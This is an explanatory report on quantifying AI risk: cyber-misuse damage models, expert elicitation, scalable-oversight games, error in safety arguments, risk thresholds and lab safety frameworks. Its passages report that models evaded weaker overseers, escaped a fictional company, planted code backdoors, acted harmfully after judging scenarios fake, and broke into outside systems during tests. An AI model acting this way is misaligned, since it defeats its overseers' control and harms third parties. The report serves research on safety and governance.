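In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied these steps to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one scenario, criminal groups of about ten people break into firms with 75 to 250 employees, copy and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. The researchers assumed ten such groups, each making 200 attacks a year. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, from getting into the network to locking the files. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gave a 6.4% chance of success. Recovering from a successful attack costs the victim about $650,000. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom of around $550,000, which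 adds an average of $165,000 per successful attack and brings the total to about $0.8 million. The expected damage without AI is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

They then used two benchmarks to account for AI. Cybench consists of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The best scores they used for late 2025 were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. They worked out roughly how hard a task an AI with those scores could complete, then asked for estimates of each quantity assuming criminals had such an AI.

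| Quantity | Without AI | With late-2025 AI (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 4 to 58 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 71 to 588 |
| Probability that an attack succeeds | 6.4% | 0.4% to 15% |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.65 million | $0.28 million to $1.8 million |
| Total damage per year | $102 million | $9 million to $1.75 billion |

The top of the final range is about 200 times the bottom, and the range includes the figure for a world without AI. For an AI that can solve the hardest tasks considered from both benchmarks, the range rises to between $30 million and $2.9 billion. Comparing averages, the researchers found that late-2025 AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. They advise against using the exact figures to make decisions. Their calculations assume that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI,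 which raises the estimates, and that defenders do not improve their protection in response.

This scenario concerns what criminals might do with a model once they have it. For an experiment inside a lab, the chain would instead consist of the number of runs, the probability that a run breaks into an outside system, the probability that a break-in does very serious damage, and the size of that damage. Suppose a lab plans 10,000 runs and assumes that each has a 1 in 12,000 chance of a break-in. It should expect 0.83 break-ins. An analyst who thinks 1 break-in in 1,000 would do more than $1 billion of damage would put the experiment's chance of causing such a loss at about 1 in 1,200. An analyst who thinks it is 1 in a million would put the chance at about 1 in 1.2 million. The lab can improve its estimate of the break-in rate by testing, but almost all of the disagreement is about what happens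 after a break-in, and there is very little data on that.

### Asking experts

For now, most of the missing numbers have to come from human judgement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also relies on experts to estimate some risks of power plants. The paper suggests that AI risk models could rely less on experts as tests become more realistic.

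Expert elicitation means collecting such judgements by a fixed procedure. For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each quantity and each level of AI ability, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their reasons at an online workshop and answered again. A full set was 50 such estimates per expert.

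The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminals or the damage from an attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a guess about the number of criminals has no upper limit. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, apparently having overlooked that value. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

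The experts also expressed uncertainty differently. Someone who disagrees with most of an equally well-informed group has some reason to give a wider range. The researchers scored how closely each expert's answers followed this pattern, where 1 is a perfect match, and the scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8. Two experts who both say they are 90% confident may therefore mean quite different things.

Human experts estimated the effects of AI in only the ransomware scenario, one of nine, because the process takes weeks or months. For the others, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different cybersecurity experts. They also had the simulated experts estimate the ransomware scenario, and the ranges in the table above come from these simulated experts. Their probability estimates came within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and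 their estimates of the total increase in risk could be less than a tenth of the human ones. The human experts may have been too pessimistic, but if they were right, the table understates the danger. Jackson and colleagues also warn that more capable models might give biased answers when asked to estimate the dangers of AI, perhaps even strategically.

The way a lab combines experts' estimates can matter as much as the estimates themselves. Suppose eight experts put the risk of an experiment at 1 in a million and a ninth puts it at 1 in 100. The median is 1 in a million, while the average is about 1 in 900. The average gives the lone pessimist's estimate more weight, which seems right when the possible harm is enormous, but it lets one badly mistaken person hold up the work. A lab should choose the method before seeing the estimates, because otherwise it could get almost any result it wanted.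 Even then, the result only summarizes what some experts believe. Virologists' estimates of the risk of a laboratory pandemic differed by a factor of more than a million, and averaging them would not have shown who was right.

### The Compton constant

Tegmark's Compton constant is the probability that people would lose control of a highly advanced AI. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, quantifies part of this problem by measuring how well weaker AI models can supervise stronger ones.

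They treated supervision as a game between a Guard and a stronger opponent, called Houdini, that tries to evade it. Each player has an Elo rating, the system used in chess, and the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)),

where *H* and *G* are the two ratings. Equal players each win half the time. A Guard rated 400 points below Houdini wins about 1 game in 11.

The researchers estimated how a model's skill at a particular game depends on its general ability. They assumed that skill stays flat until a model is able enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once the model can play no better. They used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, as a rough measure of general ability.

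The study then considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and four checks with an 80% chance each would all succeed only 41% of the time. Using more checks makes each one easier, because the gap is smaller, but creates more chances to fail. The researchers calculated the number of checks that gave the best overall chance. When the strongest model was 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, the whole chain succeeded as follows:

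| Game | What the Guard tries to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

News reports in 2025 credited Tegmark with an estimate of about 90% for the Compton constant. That is close to the failure rates in Backdoor Code and Wargames, but treating those rates as the probability of losing control assumes that a lab builds an AI that far above its best trusted overseer, the AI tries to escape, the game resembles a real attempt, and no other safeguard stops it. If the AI had a 10% chance of trying, and other safeguards stopped half of the attempts that got past the overseer, a 90% failure rate would mean a 4.5% chance of escape. Repeated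 attempts would raise that chance.

The games are also quite artificial. In Wargames, a third AI model narrated events and decided whether the AI had escaped. The same invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, appeared in 12% of the transcripts, which suggests the games drew on a narrow range of stories. Engels and colleagues accept that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out.

Their study is more useful for comparing kinds of oversight. In Debate, more capable models were better at judging but no better at misleading the judge. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the auditor, mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked. They did not hide the backdoors any better. A lab could use such results to choose an oversight method, but not to put an upper bound on the Compton constant.

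### Safety cases

A lab can combine test results, risk models and expert judgement in a safety case. Several researchers have proposed attaching a probability to each claim in the argument and calculating the confidence in the conclusion. This method requires very high confidence in every claim. Murray and colleagues point out that simple calculations also assume the claims are independent.

Suppose a safety case rests on ten claims and the lab is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If one hidden problem would make them all false, the chance could be as high as 95%. If no two would fail in the same circumstances, it could be as low as 50%. The ten confidence figures do not show which case applies, so somebody has to examine how the claims could fail.

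Murray and colleagues concede that high confidence is hard to reach with their method too, but they think that giving each estimate a range and combining the ranges by simulation can still support a conclusion with high confidence. However, a simulation includes only the uncertainties people put into it, so it can produce a narrow range for a scenario that is missing an important step.

Labs have so far mostly stated their conclusions in words, as Anthropic (2025) did in its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. An outside reviewer such as METR, which saw unredacted drafts of that report, can find a missing step or weak evidence without a number. But nobody can check whether a "very low but not negligible" risk is below a limit of, say, 1 in 100,000.

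### The chance that the argument is wrong

All of these methods are exposed to the problem in the earlier break-in example, where a 5% chance that the argument was wrong raised the total risk almost sixfold. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general formula for it and show that it matters most when the calculated risk is very small. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

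P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*),

where P(*X*|*A*) means the probability of *X* given *A*.

Suppose a lab calculates a risk of 1 in a million, but the argument behind that figure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the risk is 1 in 100 if the argument is wrong. The total risk is 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 11 in a million. About 10 of those 11 come from the possibility of a mistake. Even if the lab had calculated a risk of zero, the total would still be 10 in a million.

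A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error may well be too optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every paper received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. If the lab's argument had a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong, the total risk in the example would be about 500 in a million.

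An argument can fail because of its theory, its model or its arithmetic. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was far too low because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had a sound theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another processed them as metric.

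Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. The RHIC safety analysis based on exploding stars took about 30 steps to reach its bound, which works out at 2 in a billion a year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument had about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, more than a million times the bound. In 2005, five years after the machine started running, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. They pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. They corrected the argument and still found the risk to be extremely low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a particle physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which would be negligible next to the chance of an error in the argument.

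Ord and colleagues accept that when a calculated risk is moderate, a mistake in the calculation could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But when the calculated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can't be much lower and could be much higher. They add that even if their own argument has only a 10% chance of being right, it would raise a one in a billion estimate to about one in ten million.

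A second, independent argument can greatly reduce the problem. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. In the lab's example, the possibility of error would then add 1 in 100 million to the total risk. But two AI safety arguments often depend on a common assumption, such as that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. A 1 in 10,000 chance that this assumption is false and both arguments fail as a result would add another 1 in a million, as much as the original calculated risk.

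A lab can also reduce the harm that would follow from a mistake. Running an experiment on machines with no physical connection to the internet lowers P(*X*|not *A*), because the isolation may still work even if the lab is wrong about the model. For very small risks, such precautions are likely to help more than a more precise calculation.

### What resists measurement

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their cyber method has a problem when a new capability makes possible an attack that nobody has yet tried. If amateurs have never tried to sabotage the controls of a uranium processing plant, the number of such attackers in a world without AI is zero. Multiplying zero by any increase in capability from AI still gives zero, so somebody has to guess a starting value.

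Measured risk can be too low when models recognise tests, but it can also be too high. In Anthropic's simulated replications of its incidents, the models took severely harmful actions only after stating that something about the situation was fake. This was often true, and a model might have stopped if it had thought real people would suffer. Researchers therefore can't treat a failure rate measured in a simulation as an upper or lower bound on the rate in real use unless they can show how much the model's behaviour depends on what it believes about the situation.

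Misaligned behaviour, which conflicts with what a model's developers intended, may also have no track record. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal how severe the later misaligned behaviour would be. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. Good behaviour on one occasion is also weak evidence that a model will behave well again. One model stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real, but when the researchers replayed the situation from that point, it stopped only about 6% of the time.

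Jackson and colleagues reviewed the wider problem with help from a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. An insurer can check a flood model against records of past floods, but the catastrophes in AI risk models have not happened, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the models. Each model covers only some of the ways harm could occur, so many of the estimates may in effect be lower bounds. Adding more detail does not necessarily help, because when the data are poor, a more complicated model can look accurate while depending on guesses.

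They also found that most current risk models treat their quantities as independent without good reason. An AI that is good at writing malicious software, for instance, is probably also good at hiding it. Safeguard failures can be related too. Three safeguards that each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing have a 1 in a million chance of all failing together if the failures are independent, but a 1 in 100 chance if the same weakness defeats all of them. A model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that might be related, and experts would struggle to estimate every relationship.

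Defenders of risk modelling reply that people have to decide whether to run the experiment even without precise numbers, and that rough numbers make their judgement easier to check. Murray and colleagues point out that a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is hard to prove wrong, while a forecast of a tenfold increase can be compared with the next few years' losses. A critic who rejects a total can also say which part of the calculation is wrong. In the example of the 10,000 runs, if one analyst called the experiment "risky" and the other called it "safe", the calculation would show that they disagreed by a factor of 1,000 about what follows a break-in.

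Rough models can also give the same answer to a practical question, such as which safeguard is most effective, even when their estimates of annual damage are very different. The workshop's participants mostly expected the field to need several models built on different assumptions, much as weather forecasters combine several forecasts. Similar results would be some reason for confidence, although the models could share an error. When the results differ, researchers can look for the assumption responsible.

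This is a good reply to anyone who thinks rough numbers are worthless, but it does not show that they are good enough for every purpose. Jackson and colleagues note that a lower bound may be good enough for choosing between safeguards, while enforcing a limit on risk may call for an upper bound. Under a conditional pause, a lab would need the upper bound before resuming work. If its well-supported estimate for a few scenarios exceeds the agreed limit, the lab has good reason to wait, since adding more scenarios can only increase the total. An estimate below the limit does not give the lab equally good reason to proceed, because the omitted scenarios might be the dangerous ones.

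## How low would the risk have to be?

Even if a lab produced a defensible upper bound on a risk, it would still need to know whether that bound was low enough. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations have used numerical limits for decades, and AI policymakers could borrow from them.

### Aircraft and nuclear power stations

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for aircraft makers, sets stricter limits for worse failures. A fault in an aircraft's systems that might injure passengers should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight-hours. The limit is about once in 10 million flight-hours for a fault that could kill or seriously injure a few people, and about once in a billion for one that would normally destroy the aircraft.

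The figure of 1 in a billion goes back to British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight-hours and guessed that faulty systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted the total risk from catastrophic system failures to stay below 1 in 10 million per flight-hour. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft could have at most 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and gave each an equal share, 1 in a billion. They did not derive this number from how many deaths the public would accept, but the FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record.

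Besides setting a probability limit, the FAA generally requires that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is. For emergency lighting and some evacuation equipment, it requires particular design features instead of a probability limit, because it could not work out the probabilities of so many different emergencies. An AI regulator could similarly require that experiments whose risk nobody can estimate be physically isolated from the internet.

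Britain uses two limits for nuclear power. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a yearly risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In between, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" by adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly out of proportion to its benefit. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, traces this scheme to one of its own documents from 1992 in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. The idea remains central to the decisions of ONR, the country's nuclear regulator, and HSE notes that other dangerous industries have increasingly come under the same approach, though not always with the same limits.

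Under a rule like this, a lab whose risk fell between the two limits could continue if it had adopted every reasonable safeguard. That is more lenient than a conditional pause with a single limit. Critics find the middle category vague, and a lab and its regulator could easily disagree about whether a safeguard that delays a model by a month is reasonable.

### When one accident could kill many people

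The British nuclear limits concern the risk to one person, so they are a poor guide to global catastrophes. If an experiment had a one in a million chance each year of killing everyone on Earth, each person's yearly risk from it would be one in a million, which the British scheme calls broadly acceptable.

Regulators therefore often set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. In the simplest version, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. Some regulators, including the Dutch, have required it to be 100 times as rare.

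Existing safety rules set very different limits. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of rules for accidents that kill 1,000 people, in which the highest acceptable frequency ranged from 1 in a million a year (British rules on transporting dangerous substances) to 1 in 100 billion a year (Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels).

None of these regulators had human extinction in mind, but the risk an AI regulator allowed would depend heavily on which rule it copied. The table applies the British nuclear limits directly, scales the limits for 1,000 deaths in proportion to the death toll, and includes the limit Kent proposed in the dispute over particle colliders.

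| Rule | Highest yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| British nuclear, upper limit for one person | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| British nuclear, lower limit for one person | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| British transport, extended from 1,000 deaths | 1 in 8 trillion | 0.001 |
| Kent's proposal | 1 in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) | 0.000008 |
| Swiss installations, extended from 1,000 deaths | 1 in 800 quadrillion | 0.00000001 |

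No lab could show that it met the limits in the bottom three rows, because the chance of a mistake in its argument would be far greater than the limit. Adopting any of these limits would in effect forbid all work with a credible route to extinction. The limit in the top row would allow a risk that hardly anybody would defend in public. A workable limit for extinction has to lie between the top row and the bottom three, but the precedents don't show where.

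### Per run or per year?

A risk limit also needs a unit, such as per run or per year. If each run of an experiment has probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* runs is at most *n* × *p*, whether or not the runs are independent. If they are independent and *n* × *p* is small, the chance is very close to *n* × *p*. A limit that seems strict for one run can therefore allow a much larger risk over a year of many runs.

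| Runs a year | Yearly risk if each run has a risk of 1 in a billion | Risk allowed per run if the yearly limit is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 billion |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 trillion |

A lab that did 100,000 runs a year could meet a limit of 1 in a billion on every run and still exceed the yearly limit by a factor of 100. To show by testing alone that it met the yearly limit, the lab would need about 300 billion runs without an incident.

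The range of harms a limit covers also matters. According to Koessler and colleagues, US regulators once set three separate limits of 30 in a million for rocket launches, covering explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single combined limit of 100 in a million, which kept the total about the same. If an AI regulator applied the same limit to each experiment, a lab could split a dangerous project into ten experiments and be allowed ten times the risk. The period covered matters as well, since a rule that counted only harm within 12 months would miss a biological weapon that took three years to build.

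### Limits proposed for AI

Koessler and colleagues of the Centre for the Governance of AI don't propose a number. They want companies to choose a limit on risk, work out which model capabilities would push risk above it, and rely mainly on tests for those capabilities. But a fixed limit gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Since the estimates are unreliable anyway, the researchers think risk limits should for now inform decisions but not determine them. A company that exceeded a limit might have to notify its board or do more tests, and a regulator might get a veto. The conditional pause is stricter, because work could continue only if the estimated risk was within the limit.

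They also warn about measuring only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline. If the baseline includes the models that competitors are expected to build, each company could justify its own recklessness by pointing to the recklessness it expects from the others.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues at Berkeley (2025) take a firmer position in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, regarding some risks as "absolute", meaning that no benefit could justify them. But their recommended thresholds describe capabilities and contain almost no figures. For example, a model crosses the threshold for weapons of mass destruction if it is substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet and technical manuals. The researchers leave the percentages in their examples blank and ask for a margin of safety to cover the uncertainty. For models whose weights anyone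 can download, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert.

Raman and colleagues also describe two ways to compare an uncertain estimate with a threshold. A lab could check that its average estimate is below the threshold, or that the top of its confidence interval is. For example, if a lab estimates that a model makes attackers 10% more successful, with an interval from 0% to 40%, the model passes a 20% threshold by the first method and fails by the second. The researchers recommend a larger study whenever the interval overlaps the threshold.

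*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) attempts to calculate thresholds. For AI misuse, it follows the method of Murray and colleagues and estimates that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime, which it puts at about $500 billion without AI. It takes its reference for acceptable harm, $1 billion, from California's SB 53. Safeguards would therefore have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of what unrestricted public release would give them.

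Anterola and colleagues present most of their inputs as illustrative guesses. They also apply the $1 billion figure to a year's total damage, but the law applies it to a single incident. About 73% of their estimated damage comes from huge numbers of fairly small crimes, such as password theft and email fraud.

The estimated damage from a model that only a lab's staff can use is below $10 million a year, well within the limit of $1 billion. But that estimate covers only misuse by insiders and theft of the model. It leaves out the possibility that a model breaks into other companies' systems during a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. The limit could also allow a very small chance of an enormous disaster. If a death counts as $10 million, roughly the value that US agencies use, $1 billion a year equals 100 expected deaths, which would permit a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 80 million.

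They propose a minimum standard for cyberattacks that doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A model should trigger extra safeguards once it can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network within a fixed computing budget. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had done so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The researchers concluded that they could not yet set a limit for biological weapons, because sophisticated attacks are almost unknown and no established test covers the whole route to one.

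For AI that speeds up AI research, they propose a limit on the pace of progress, which is crossed if progress is at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. By their measure, Anthropic's models improved by 16 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, or about 44 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast as before, which is below the limit. They derived the factor of five from the companies' own thresholds and did not estimate how much harm such a pace would cause.

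### What the law fixes and leaves open

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as Anterola and colleagues summarise them, define a catastrophic risk as one of materially contributing to more than $1 billion in damage, or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. These figures set how large the harm must be, but not how probable. California requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", a phrase that one lab might apply to a 1 in 1,000 chance and another only to a 1 in 20 chance. The state can penalise a developer only for breaking its own safety framework.

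The European Union comes closer to requiring a limit. Companies can sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define in advance how they will decide whether each serious risk is acceptable, allow a safety margin, and proceed with development or release only if they judge the risks acceptable. This is much like a conditional pause, except that each company writes its own criteria and can express them as capabilities instead of probabilities. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made a similar but looser promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk.

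### What people would lose by waiting

Many regulators set limits by considering what people gain from an activity as well as the harm it could do. American nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, its main rival as a source of electricity. Shipping regulators used airlines' revenue to measure aviation's economic benefit, divided it by the number of deaths aviation causes, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because a company's revenue leaves out much of the value of a scientific discovery.

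In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones uses a simple model of the trade-off. It assumes that using advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance each year of human extinction. Jones asks when society should stop using it, if it can stop at any time and keep the gains so far, ending both the growth and the risk.

The answer depends on how much people value being alive compared with being richer. Let *v* be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption and brings a 1% chance of losing everything, so society should continue as long as

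0.10 > 0.01 × *v*,

or in other words until *v* reaches 10. Jones puts *v* at about 6 today, so it is worth starting. As people get richer, however, extra consumption matters less to them and *v* rises.

The result depends heavily on how quickly *v* rises. Under one common assumption, that every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, *v* reaches 10 after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is about 33%. If the value of extra consumption falls off somewhat faster, as many economists believe, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start, because *v* is already above the level at which it should stop.

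Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI would lengthen their lives. Extra years of life make up for a risk of extinction better than extra wealth does, because they are the same kind of good that extinction would destroy.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom extends that idea in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only the interests of people alive now. On average, they can expect to live about another 40 years. Bostrom calculates that if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Building it would then increase the average person's expected lifespan, compared with never building it, as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

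The 97% depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only five years to the average life, the same calculation would give 11% (1 − 40/45). The calculation also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, whereas a pause only postpones it. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. With a risk of 20% today, waiting a year improves the average person's prospects in Bostrom's basic set-up if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Bostrom therefore finds that, under many of his assumptions, the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

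Bostrom's earlier work supports the opposite conclusion because it counts future generations. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that a utilitarian who cares about everyone who might ever live should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. No experiment could settle this disagreement, because it is about whether future lives should count.

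Jones's figures lead to a similar conclusion about short delays. Losing three months of growth at 10% a year would leave consumption about 2.5% lower than otherwise. With *v* at 6, that loss is as bad as a 0.4% chance of extinction (2.5% ÷ 6), or about 1 in 240, so a three-month halt to all AI progress would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than that. Pausing one experiment at one lab would reduce consumption far less, so a much smaller reduction in risk would justify it.

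These risks seem huge beside the limits for aircraft, but they cover the whole transition to advanced AI. A regulator could divide such a total among activities, as the British did for Concorde. If society accepted a total extinction risk of 4% and expected 40,000 hazardous experiments along the way, each experiment's equal share would be one in a million. A strict limit on each experiment may therefore be equivalent to Jones's 4%, even if some people find the strict limit absurd and others find the 4% outrageous.

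### Who should make the trade?

Jones's calculation is for a society that weighs everyone's interests. A lab has its own gains to consider, and even an unselfish lab would have to choose between people who want different things. A 90-year-old with heart disease might accept a risk that a healthy 20-year-old would refuse, and parents might care more about their children's survival than about living to 1,400.

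Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The comparison is reasonable for someone deciding about their own life. But a surgeon needs the patient's consent even when the operation would clearly raise the patient's life expectancy, and nobody has asked for the consent of the eight billion people whom building superintelligence would put at risk.

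Supporters of continuing the research can answer that nobody has agreed to a delay either. That counts against setting the risk limit at zero, but it doesn't give a private company the authority to choose the limit. Governments make such decisions for people who disagree with them, but voters can remove a government.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a 2025 paper by Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, makes the same distinction, citing Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr believed that technical experts in a democracy should measure a risk and let society decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit equal to the ordinary risks of daily life, about 1 in 10,000 a year for each person, which is the same as Britain's upper limit. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of taking this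 decision away from society and using talk of an arms race with China to justify looser standards, particularly for military systems.

Other researchers also want someone other than the companies to decide. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. Raman and colleagues cite a survey of AI experts in which 51% to 78% agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. They add that countries may reasonably disagree, since damage that a rich country could repair might be catastrophic for a poor one. This is a problem for any national limit on AI, because an American regulator answers to American voters, but an escaped model or an engineered virus could do harm anywhere.

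Regulators would still need help from the labs, which know most about what their models can do, while governments know more about possible attackers and weak points in national defences. It might work for a legislature to set the total risk allowed in a year, a regulator to divide it among the labs, and each lab to show that its planned work fits within its share, with outsiders checking the estimate. If the total were 1 in a million and five labs had equal shares, each lab's limit would be 1 in 5 million. A sixth lab could start work only if the other five gave up part of their shares.

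## What do labs require of themselves before risky training and testing?

No regulator has yet set a numerical limit on the risk of an AI training run or test, so labs set their own limits in documents called safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and twelve companies now have one, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised a framework but not published one when the study was done. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not promised one.

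### From a threat to a decision

The frameworks differ in detail, but most follow a similar sequence. For cyberattacks it might go like this:

1. Staff describe a threat, such as criminals using a model to shut down hospitals' computers.
2. They choose a capability threshold, the level of hacking ability at which a model would make that threat much more serious.
3. They design an early-warning test, often a set of hacking exercises that software can mark.
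4. They add a safety margin by setting the alarm below the threshold, because a model may improve between tests or do better with better tools.
5. If a model sets off the alarm, the lab must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further, such as filters that block harmful requests or tighter security around the weights.
6. A named person or committee decides whether the test results and the safeguards are good enough.

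METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists conditions for halting development, in case a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

Labs use capability thresholds because what a model can do is easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe. But a threshold limits risk only if the test detects the capability and the safeguards work. A lab could meet every requirement in its framework and still be unable to give an upper bound on the risk.

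The safety margin is hard to get right. An early version of Anthropic's policy required a sixfold margin in scale between the point where tests gave a warning and the point of danger. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in the policy's version history that its tests in one area were not designed to establish this margin. It could not predict the margin with confidence, so staff relied on observation and rough forecasts. Some tests also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, which can make the model look less capable than it is. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

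Much also depends on what a lab does when the results are unclear. Suppose a safety team thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is over a threshold. A lab that adds safeguards only after showing that a model is dangerous would not add them yet. A lab that adds them unless it can rule out the danger would add them now and keep them until better tests lowered the estimate to, say, 1%.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both followed the more cautious rule of strengthening safeguards before establishing that a model needs them. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did much the same that year when its models became more capable in biology. But neither company's policy gives a figure for how unlikely a danger must be to count as ruled out.

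### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a 2023 policy, covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has "High" capability if it would make an existing route to severe harm much more dangerous, and "Critical" capability if it could open up an unprecedented one.

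In cybersecurity, for example, a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In self-improvement, one sign of Critical capability is that a model produces a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

| Stage | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Security controls | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, with a halt until OpenAI has specified what would meet the standard |
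| Large-scale internal use | For cybersecurity, safeguards against misaligned behaviour | Same as for development |
| Release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Same as for High |

OpenAI therefore has to show fairly little before a training run unless it expects the model to reach Critical. Under the framework, the company usually tests a model when it plans to deploy it, and tests earlier only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk during development. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were not rated Critical, so the strictest rules for development did not apply to them.

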